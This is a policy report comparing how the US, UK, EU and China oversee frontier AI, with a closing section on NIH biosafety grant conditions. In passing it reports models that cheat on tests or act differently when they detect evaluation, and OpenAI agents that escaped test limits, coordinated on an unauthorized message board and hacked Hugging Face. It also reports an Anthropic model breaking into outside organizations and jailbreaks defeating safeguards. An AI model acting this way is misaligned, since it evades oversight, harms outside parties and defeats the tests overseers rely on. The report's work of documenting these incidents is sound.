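Much of the center's other work is on methods for evaluating and monitoring AI. NIST lists a paper on the statistics of evaluating language models, another on monitoring AI after release, and agreements with the nonprofit OpenMined and with the General Services Administration, which wants evaluations to inform federal purchasing. The center's staff have also written about models that cheat on tests, a basic problem for anyone who relies on the scores.

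Two documents from the fall of 2026 are closer to the original institute's purpose. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October by NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents do something they weren't told to do. Agents are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that get around the limits its operator has set. The practices, which would all be familiar to an AI safety researcher from 2023, include monitoring for such incidents, keeping evidence, containing the agent before restarting it, and notifying the government.

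NIST opened a draft of the second document, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment on November 24, with comments due by February 22, 2027. Uplift is how much better people do at a task, such as planning an attack, with an AI system than without one.

### Leaders and reports in 2026

The center had three heads in four months. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, led it for four days in April. Khanna writes that many people blame his departure on the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the administration had labeled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". There was a reasonable case against appointing Burns, since the center tests Anthropic's competitors and a director from one developer might favor it or seem to. But officials presumably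 knew where he had worked when they appointed him.

Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, came next and left in July. Bennet reports that a department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim, while Khanna cites reports that the White House pushed Fall out. The official's version is plausible, but it would mean the government had no permanent candidate ready after removing Burns. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Commerce officials expected to name a successor within weeks, but there still wasn't one in November.

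The center stopped publishing reports between the two departures. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order creating a system for reviewing frontier models. The NSA decides which models qualify, and companies can volunteer them for review before release. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the aim as finding and repairing flaws in time. Treasury, the NSA and CISA were to develop a classified way of measuring the models' hacking abilities. A week later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports while they carried out the order.

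Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the report and describes a fight inside the administration, in which some officials objected that the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. The center was to continue testing, but its results would be for readers inside government.

The best argument for the pause is security. Models had become so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic had held back a general release of one, Mythos, and a detailed public report on such a model could help attackers choose their tools. The NSA also knows more about cyberattacks than a small office in the Commerce Department.

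Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, accepted much of this but still wanted the reports back. In a letter of June 26 to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, he praised the NSA's expertise but asked that the center publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the center's reports had steered businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. In a letter of August 13, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the removal of both directors, the missing agreement documents and the blocked reports, and set a deadline of September 1. The complaints therefore came from both parties and began two months before the August date that ABC News gives for Congress's first questions.

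The center published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 after the June instruction, so the claim in an Associated Press story on ABC News that it stopped publishing is an exaggeration. Including DeepSeek V4 Pro, it published at least three model assessments in 2026, close to the four that NIST had planned for 2027 on its existing budget. But all three cover Chinese models, so the public has learned little from the center about the American models that most Americans use.

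Khanna adds that the center's recent reports on Chinese models leave out propaganda and censorship, although the administration, in its AI Action Plan, had told the center to study both.

This pattern does not fit the security argument well. Kimi K3 is free to download and cannot be recalled, so publishing a report on its weak safeguards was an odd choice if the worry was about tipping off attackers. A defender of the policy could fairly answer that attackers would soon have found out anyway and that businesses needed the warning, but the same reasoning applies to widely used American models.

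### Reporting to the White House

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the center, so the details are uncertain.

Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. A more optimistic view is that a tiny office deep inside the Commerce Department needs powerful supporters, and being closer to the president could bring it attention and money. That matters because the center gets about an eighth as much funding as its UK counterpart.

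The center has never been independent in the way a court or a central bank is. It answers to a commerce secretary whom the president can fire, and Cairncross had stopped its reports in June without any special reporting line. An informal arrangement still weakens oversight, even if the officials involved behave well, because it leaves less of a record. Congress can ask for a copy of an order that a secretary signs, but a phone call asking for a report to be toned down may leave no document to request.

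The center's greater influence is so far mostly a hope. The administration did ask for more money, and the center has issued guidance with the NSA, which suggests that it still has a place in the new system. But the request came in the spring, well before the new system, and the center still had no permanent director. The optimists will have a much better case if reports on American models resume or if the White House pushes Congress for the full $27 million.

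### Neglect, hostility or a change of purpose

The center is small because it has been neglected. Congress capped its funding at $10 million in 2026, the same as in 2024, even though the models it was supposed to test had become far more capable. Congress is more to blame than the administration, which asked for nearly three times as much for 2027. But the administration left the center without a permanent head, and more funding can't make up for that for long.

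Hostility best explains what happened to Burns, though it may have been directed at Anthropic more than at safety testing. It doesn't explain the whole record as well, because the budget request made the center the only growing program at an agency the administration was cutting by more than a quarter. An administration that wanted to kill the center is unlikely to have done that, and it could have closed the center, since no statute prevented it.

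A change of purpose explains more of the record than either. The administration wants a testing body that helps American companies sell AI, watches China and looks for security threats, and the center's mission, planned spending and choice of public reports mostly fit those aims. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) also treats the move from safety to standards as more than a change of name. Officials who support the change can say they kept the useful part of the institute, the testing of concrete dangers, and dropped a vaguer agenda that might have slowed the industry.

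But even a government with those aims would have wanted a director and published the findings on Chinese propaganda it had requested. The lack of a director and the unpublished findings look more like the results of officials competing for control. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) is harsher, and blames cuts to agencies, contradictory aims and susceptibility to outside interests for weakening trust in the government's ability to oversee AI.

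The center's record on outside interests is ambiguous. OpenAI had called for a stronger center shortly before the pause and had also requested more funding for it. A company might want that because it values competent testers, or because it prefers a voluntary partner to a regulator that could block a release. Either way, the order to stop publishing went against OpenAI's requests, so the order is a poor example of industry capture.

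## The UK AI Security Institute, 2023 to 2026

The UK AI Security Institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in April 2023 with £100 million. The US center, by contrast, began with borrowed staff and no money of its own. Ministers wanted the taskforce to help Britain build large AI models as well as make them safe. Safety soon became its main focus, especially after June, when Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned about a race to superhuman AI, became its chair. The science department had only one full-time researcher on frontier AI at the time, so his first job was recruitment.

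In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, but it didn't commit them to anything specific. More important for oversight, a smaller group of governments at the summit, without China, agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before and after release.

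Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that same week, to carry out those tests, do research and share what it learned. The institute was not a regulator and had no say over whether a company released a model. There was a good argument for this design in 2023. Nobody knew how to test frontier models well, so rules might have written bad tests into law. Companies would also probably share more with scientists who couldn't fine them.

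### From safety to security

Labour won the July 2024 general election and kept the institute. The new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025 that it would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*.

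The institute's remit stopped covering bias and freedom of speech. Its original plans had included harms to society such as bias, and its researchers kept studying how well chatbots persuade people. Whether the change mattered depends on who else was working on these issues. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes AI tools that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. It also found that many regulators deal with some of AI's harms but no single body coordinates them. The institute would have been an odd choice to coordinate them, since it tests models and has no authority over prisons or employers. Still, the government gave up some expertise on bias without giving anyone else clear responsibility for it.

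Another criticism was of the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that frontier models are themselves a security risk because they are vulnerable to cyberattack, and that the partnership signaled a turn toward using them in defense. The AI Security Institute needs help from people with access to weapons secrets to judge whether a chatbot's instructions for making a weapon would work. But a government that wants to use these models for defense has less reason to welcome bad news about them.

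After its change of name, the institute still covered the risk that people could lose control of advanced AI, which was a large part of "safety" in 2023. In *AI Security Institute*, a government answer in the House of Lords, Baroness Lloyd (2025) listed "risks from autonomous systems" among the institute's subjects. A year later its directors warned the prime minister about AI that builds better AI. Britain's renaming therefore changed less than the one in Washington, which came four months after Britain's and brought a new mission to help the industry.

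### Money, staff and computing

In 2025 the institute got a multiyear budget. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that £240 million of the government's £2 billion for its AI plan would go to the institute. According to Highways Magazine, the £2 billion covers the financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, so the institute would get an average of £60 million a year, compared with the £50 million a year that CSIS estimated in 2024. A four-year settlement lets managers hire people and start long projects without waiting for the annual budget fights that the US center goes through.

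The extra £120 million in October 2026 increased the four-year total by half. HM Treasury announced it without saying which years it covers. If the money is for the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have about £100 million a year. If it has to last longer, the yearly increase will be smaller. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives a figure of £500 million, but this also includes AI-powered cyber defenses and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

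By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and advertised salaries of up to about £145,000. That pay is high for the British civil service but well below what AI companies offer, so the institute also uses interesting work and early access to new models to attract people.

The institute has priority use of the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers. The largest is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said in 2023 would rival Europe's most powerful machines for AI. In the 2025 Spending Review, the government promised to expand the resource twentyfold. The institute can use these computers to run experiments on models that anyone can download, but they don't help it examine a closed model whose weights stay on the developer's own machines.

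### Tests and grants

The institute's own staff do most of its work, building tests and running them on new models. In 2024 the institute released its testing software, Inspect, for free, so outsiders can repeat many of the tests or find faults in them.

The institute also pays for outside research. Early grants of up to £200,000 funded work on how AI affects society and infrastructure. The institute launched its largest scheme, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with about £15 million. It offers grants of up to £1 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. The funding comes from a coalition that includes the Canadian government, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which supplies computing time. OpenAI joined in February 2026 with £5.6 million, which brought the total to around £27 million.

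The institute's grantees accept roughly the terms that come with any British government grant. They can spend the money only on agreed costs, must report on progress, and can't use it for lobbying. But the institute has no comparable way to set terms for the companies whose models it tests.

### How the institute gets models before release

A developer that wants its model tested gives the institute access for a limited time before release, and sometimes provides a version without the usual safeguards. The testers send their results to the developer and may publish some of them, leaving out commercial secrets and anything that would help an attacker.

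Every step depends on the company's consent. The company can refuse access, offer it too late to be useful, or withhold the version without safeguards. It can also release the model even after a bad result. In April 2024, six months after Bletchley, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only major developer to have given the institute anything close to access before release. Cooperation then improved, and later that year the institute and its US counterpart tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic together.

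In return, the companies get testing by staff who can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, and who find flaws before customers or criminals do. They can also point to the testing when someone proposes a law. These are decent reasons to cooperate on most models, but they are weakest when cooperation matters most, when a serious finding would delay a valuable product while competitors kept going.

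*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) sets out three requirements for holding anyone accountable: an overseer must be able to see what they do, make them justify it before a competent body, and impose consequences. The institute can see some of what AI companies do, as long as the companies agree, but nobody in Britain can impose consequences on them. Parliament has made them justify some of their conduct. On October 13, 2026, a House of Commons committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with the institute, immediately after former OpenAI and Anthropic employees had testified about why they left.

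With the power to demand access to models, the institute would still need better science. Rost notes that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and behave differently, which full access to their weights doesn't fix.

Testing before release can also come too late. *AI safety and ARIA governance*, a letter of September 4, 2026 from Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, described how several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test in July. They coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The harm happened during the developer's own testing, so an inspector who arrived just before release would have missed it. Onwurah asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

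*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps. They include the absence of a legal right to access models, controls on how companies train models and use them internally, compulsory incident reporting, and a power to stop dangerous work. The committee has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, so the demand for legal powers isn't confined to one party.

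### The law that hasn't come

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In March 2025 the minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the government still meant to legislate on them. But when asked in July whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should handle most AI systems "at the point of use". Lloyd gave much the same answer in October when asked about binding powers.

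The strongest argument for regulating AI at the point of use is that one model can both write advertisements and help diagnose cancer, and a medical regulator knows far more about diagnosis than an AI institute does. The argument doesn't cover agents that escape from a developer's test, because no hospital or bank has used them yet and no existing regulator is clearly in charge.

In September 2026 Kanishka Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This leaves room for a law but commits the government to nothing. The bill closest to passing, on cyber security and resilience, would cover data centers and make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would help Britain withstand an attack by an AI agent, but its main duties fall on the organizations under attack. As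 of early December 2026, the institute still has no statutory powers.

On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and might work inside the companies. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Byrne asked whether the companies would accept this, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about its use of AI for safety work. Burnham answered that people at the companies had told him intervention was needed. For now he is offering the institute's help to companies that want it, and he hopes to agree on international rules when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The institute is due to publish proposed standards for those talks.

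### The biosecurity lab and its company credits

The £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab in the October package will use AI to spot disease outbreaks early and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, whereas the institute tests AI systems. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will be an independent nonprofit with its own scientific advisory committee.

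OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that none of this is cash. The lab can't use the credits to pay a virologist or switch to a cheaper supplier. It will probably build its methods around the two companies' models and might have to buy access at full price once the credits run out.

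The lab is a separate body, so the institute doesn't need these credits to do its tests. But either company could cut back its support for the lab if the institute published a damaging finding about its model. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether ministers had softened a report to protect that support.

The Alignment Project poses a more direct problem because the institute runs the fund, which includes money from companies it tests. OpenAI said its contribution would not influence which projects received grants. That is reassuring about individual grants, but the institute might still hesitate to offend a donor.

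### Independence and unwelcome findings

The institute's basic reply to such doubts is that it is part of government and taxpayers pay for its tests. Developers therefore can't dismiss its staff or cut their salaries, as they can with their own safety teams. The institute can also point to its published work.

In May 2024 the institute reported that simple tricks could get past the safeguards of all five language models it had examined, which it didn't name. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, though some had become much harder to beat. The findings were unwelcome to an industry that advertises its safeguards. Leaving out names made them less useful to customers but probably made it easier for the developers to keep cooperating.

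The institute has also published unwelcome results about a named model. In November 2024, after joint tests with its US counterpart, it reported that jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's refusals) could routinely defeat the version of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards that it had tested.

This is weaker evidence of independence than it first appears, because Anthropic had volunteered the model for testing, the results came out about a month after its release, and the institute noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems. Stronger evidence would be a report, published before a model's release, that named the company and contradicted its claim that the model was safe.

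The institute has been blunter with the government. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated November 29, its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, while stressing how uncertain they were. They also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham had the letter published the next day. It helped that the warning suited a prime minister who wanted to lead on the issue. In Washington, by contrast, officials had told the US center to pause its public reports.

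Parliament has had more trouble getting a response from the institute. The Business and Trade Committee (2026), as Byrne's committee was then called, complained in September that the institute had still not confirmed a meeting almost two months after the committee requested one in July. The institute testified in October. Because it asks companies to be open, it should probably answer legislators faster.

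On the available evidence, the institute is independent enough to publish findings that embarrass the industry in general, but it is unclear how far it could go against a particular company. Its reliance on voluntary access threatens its independence more than the credits do, because the Treasury could replace £200 million if it had to but could not buy access to a model whose owner refused.

### Why governments kept it

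Sunak's government founded the institute, Keir Starmer's renamed it and gave it a four-year budget, and Burnham's added to that budget within months of taking office. Ministers, chancellors and departments also changed during this period. Burnham credited Sunak in front of the committee and called the institute "a global asset". One of its two directors in 2026, Henry de Zoete, had advised Sunak on AI.

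This is partly because each government found its own use for the institute. For Sunak, it was a lasting result of his summit. Kyle presented security as a condition for economic growth, and Burnham needs the institute's scientists for the G20. Even a minister who opposed slowing AI could support it. In April 2026, according to Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, the technology secretary called a pause in AI development "a double betrayal" and cited the institute as an example of government working in new ways.

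The institute also gives Britain, a medium-sized country, some influence over technology developed mostly elsewhere. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article in Parliament's *House* magazine, Taylor (2026) credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China, but warns that it is on "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

The institute has had few enemies, because it costs little by government standards and can't block anyone's product. Critics want Parliament to give it the power to stop a release. If that happens, companies that now praise its expertise will have a reason to lobby against its budget, and ministers will have to defend it when its decisions drive away an investment they wanted.

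## The European Union and China

In the European Union and China, developers have legal duties to the state, whereas British testers see a new model only if its developer agrees. The EU and China also pay for tests, but they rely more on law.

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and has applied in stages since. Since August 2025, it has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), could not enforce those duties until August 2, 2026.

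### What the AI Office can demand

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". These include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

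Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers the office can use in sequence. It can order a developer to hand over documents. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code. Finally, it can order the developer to fix a problem, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also accept a developer's promises and make them legally binding. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which for Alphabet would be more than €9 billion.

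Developers don't need the office's approval before releasing a model, so this is still weaker than drug regulation.

The office has also set up what McCubbins and Schwartz would call fire alarms. Employees can report violations through a confidential whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain through a separate channel. A panel of 60 independent scientists can issue an alert that gives the office grounds for an evaluation.

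### The code of practice

The Act describes developers' duties in general terms. A voluntary code of practice, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, gives developers a detailed way to comply. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed it, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta did not sign, but both must still obey the Act.

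Christoph notes that the Commission has promised to trust signatories more and send other developers more requests for information. This is a sensible use of a small staff if signing indicates how a company behaves, but it may be a weak indicator, since a careless company could sign too. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarizes an open letter in which three advocacy groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in tests.

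### Staff, money and research

Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety unit and 34 in regulation and compliance. Most of the others work on promoting AI in fields such as robotics and health. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists both enforcing the rules and encouraging adoption among the office's tasks. An office that does both may hesitate to strictly regulate a technology it wants Europeans to use.

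Transformer put the office's initial funding at €46.5 million, less than half the UK institute's initial £100 million. The office has also been slow to hire. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, applicants had to be EU citizens, and recruitment took months. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission didn't announce an appointment until the summer of 2026. At least two of the office's staff moved to the UK institute in 2025.

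Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people, but Soares found that the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. They may also do less for frontier safety than the headlines suggested. In a financial statement on the Council of the EU's website, the Commission requests them because amendments to the Act would have the office supervise many finished AI products as well as the models underneath. The Commission says current staffing is "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision" and estimates that the new work would require 53 full-time posts, 15 of them filled by moving existing staff, and about €7.7 million in 2027. The money would come from existing EU programs.

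The clearest figure for safety research is a €9 million tender from May 2025, described in MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). Five of its six lots cover particular risks, including loss of control. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the winners of the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. This work is useful, but it is closer to testing models than to developing new ways of making them safe.

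SecureBio (2026), a member of that consortium, lists the nonprofit SaferAI as another member. SaferAI also helped organize a public letter in July urging the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". An office with few qualified contractors to choose from will sometimes pay groups that criticize it, which is acceptable as long as they continue to do so.

### What the EU delayed

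In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the resulting law delays rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some that employers or public authorities use, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until August 2, 2028. The law was published on July 24, 2026, nine days before the original deadline, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

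The best argument for waiting was that the technical standards weren't ready, so companies would have had to guess how to comply. Industry had also lobbied for relief. The same law added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The delay did not affect the rules on general-purpose models, so for frontier safety, the extra work the amendments gave the AI Office may be a bigger problem than the delay.

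### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. Mätzler describes the office's earlier supervision as "very cooperative". Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some leading developers how they stop people or an AI from stealing a model, and how much access they give outside evaluators. The office asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

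The agents that escaped from tests last summer are a harder case. OpenAI's had hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organizations. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman said on September 11 that the EU could recall models "in extreme cases". According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office then decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and demanded more. Uuk adds that in November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

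Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, but the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies (summarized in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So far there have been no fines. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so the companies can argue that it doesn't apply. The Commission will probably answer that failing to foresee the escape was itself a failure of risk assessment. If the companies win, the EU will have much weaker powers during testing, when a model is newest and its developer knows least about it.

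### Who makes AI safety policy in China

The Cyberspace Administration, which also oversees internet censorship, is China's main regulator of public AI services. It shares the work with several ministries and the state planning agency. A standards committee, TC260, turns broad policy into technical guidance, and CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, advises officials and tests products. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, has covered CAICT's 2026 safety assessments, for which companies register and receive certificates.

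The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials apply it to censorship, data protection, crime and runaway AI. China Media Project (2025) warns that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to this idea of safety, and that parts of it are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

### Rules on content and rules on catastrophe

China's core rules for chatbots are the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services. They require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid incitement to overthrow the state. A company whose service could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, which in practice lets officials keep a chatbot off the market. This veto before release is the strongest of the oversight tools, and China uses it mostly to control what chatbots say.

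Under TC260's 2024 technical guidance, developers should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of sampled answers should be acceptable. Some of the questions cover discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing, which also concern regulators elsewhere. But no published rule seems to set a comparable pass mark for loss of control or help with weapons.

The 2023 measures also exclude research and development that doesn't reach the Chinese public. A Chinese agent that escaped during a test could raise much the same legal question that OpenAI's agent has raised in Brussels, although Chinese officials can also use other laws and informal pressure.

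Developers have some influence over the rules. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a binding regulation on humanlike AI services. The final text dropped requirements that industry would have struggled to meet but banned virtual partners for minors outright. This looks more like ordinary bargaining than regulatory capture, since protections for children became stricter.

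Chinese officials have paid more attention to catastrophic risks, mostly through reports and guidance. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. By September 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the national regulator was warning about loss of control and AI's role in biological risks, and TC260 had published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework is guidance, so developers can depart from it without breaking the law.

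### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, as its counterpart to the UK institute. The association is a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks, and its most visible work has been diplomacy and organizing meetings. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, it hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety, where a senior think-tank official warned about weapons of mass destruction (Concordia AI's *Special Edition*).

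The association also gathered safety commitments from Chinese companies. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was missing from the second round and that no Chinese company had fulfilled the pledges it made at the 2024 summit in Seoul. Compliance was also uneven among companies outside China.

The member institutions do most of the technical work. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, for example, worked with Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that promotes AI safety, on a framework for managing frontier risks and published results from its own tests. The state funds such research through its laboratories and grants, but no reliable public total exists. Chinese experts have discussed setting a minimum level of safety funding, which suggests that officials had not set one.

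Outsiders can read China's rules and many of the standards, but they can't verify whether the confidential security assessments look for dangerous capabilities, what officials learn from them, or whether companies keep their promises. Much of what English readers know comes from Concordia AI, which is well informed but has to stay on good terms with the institutions it describes. Some of the ignorance is avoidable. Rost, for example, left China out of a comparison of AI governance because judging it fairly would have required reading regulations in Chinese.

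### Legal power without enough staff

| Where to look | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Budget line | Modest but visible, including €9 million for outside tests | No public total for AI safety |
| Legal basis | A detailed statute with large fines | Binding rules on public services, mostly guidance on frontier risks |
| Access to models | A legal right, with a dispute over research | Assessment before public launch, with unknown depth on frontier risks |
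| Publication of findings | Little so far from the first requests | Standards and some test results, but not the official assessments |
| Who is in charge | A Commission office that also promotes AI | Several state bodies under Party leadership |

On these signs, the EU is closest to conditional oversight, although its conditions come from a law rather than a grant. China is harder to classify because it regulates content strictly but seems to be moving from neglect toward guidance on catastrophic risk.

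A government can neglect safety by passing a strong law and hiring nobody to enforce it. The EU has hired some staff, but Chloé Touzet of SaferAI counts only about 35 people working on enforcement. Legal powers help each of them do more, because developers have to do the paperwork and the office can hire outside testers. Touzet told Soares that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That could work for information requests, but officials would still have to judge whether the answers are true, and a fine or recall would need evidence that survives a court challenge from companies with far more engineers and lawyers.

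The office needs to be able to evaluate a frontier model against its developer's wishes and defend the result. If it still can't after a year or two, and EU governments have refused it the staff, it will be fair to call that neglect. A law that nobody can enforce may even do harm, because the public will assume that somebody is checking.

### Attention without a free press or elections

In Europe, campaigners can write open letters, members of the European Parliament can sign them, and journalists can ask the Commission why it hasn't acted. Voters influence the Commission only indirectly, but officials have to explain themselves in public.

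Chinese officials also respond to public concern, particularly when it might cause unrest or embarrass the Party. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes how OpenClaw, an AI agent, made agent safety a national issue and drew responses from cybersecurity authorities, state media and senior officials. The government can respond faster than a democracy would. But it can also choose which risks people hear about, so heavy coverage in state media is better evidence of what leaders care about than of what the public cares about.

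The summer's escapes became public because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them. If a Chinese laboratory had a similar accident, it might tell officials, and nobody else might ever find out. Open weights partly make up for this by letting outsiders examine the models, as the American and British report on Kimi K3 in July showed. In October Concordia AI reported that Kimi was curbing cyber offense. Chinese censors couldn't stop the foreign report's warning, though it may have had nothing to do with Kimi's change.

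## Safety conditions on US biology grants, 1974 to 2026

Since 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has used the threat of withdrawing funding to make biologists follow safety rules that Congress never passed. It can't fine a university or close its laboratories. The rules for recombinant DNA, which scientists make by splicing together genetic material from different organisms, came out of negotiation and are still in force. The rules for research that makes pathogens more dangerous went through several versions before May 2025, when President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for such work.

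### The 1974 pause and the Asilomar meeting

By the spring of 1974, biologists could move a gene from almost any organism into bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford and a few colleagues worried that somebody would give antibiotic resistance to a bacterium that causes disease, or put cancer-causing genes into a harmless one. *We've Been Here Before*, by Aidinoff and Kaiser, points out that the work needed only benchtop equipment, so it could go on in ordinary university buildings in the middle of cities. David Baltimore, who met with Berg at MIT, recalled of some experiments that "we didn't want to see them done at all". That July the group published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until they understood the risks better.

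The physicist Leo Szilard had made a milder request in 1939, asking colleagues not to publish their findings on nuclear fission. Some refused, and Soviet physicists noticed that fission papers were missing from American journals and took this as a sign that fission mattered for weapons. Berg's group asked for more but had more success, partly because its members were leaders in the field and had asked NIH to write rules, so anyone who ignored them might have trouble getting their next grant.

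In February 1975 Berg and others held a meeting at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to work out what should replace the pause. Nearly everyone there was a life scientist. The attendees recommended matching the containment for each experiment to its estimated risk, and putting off the most dangerous work.

### The 1976 guidelines and the review committee

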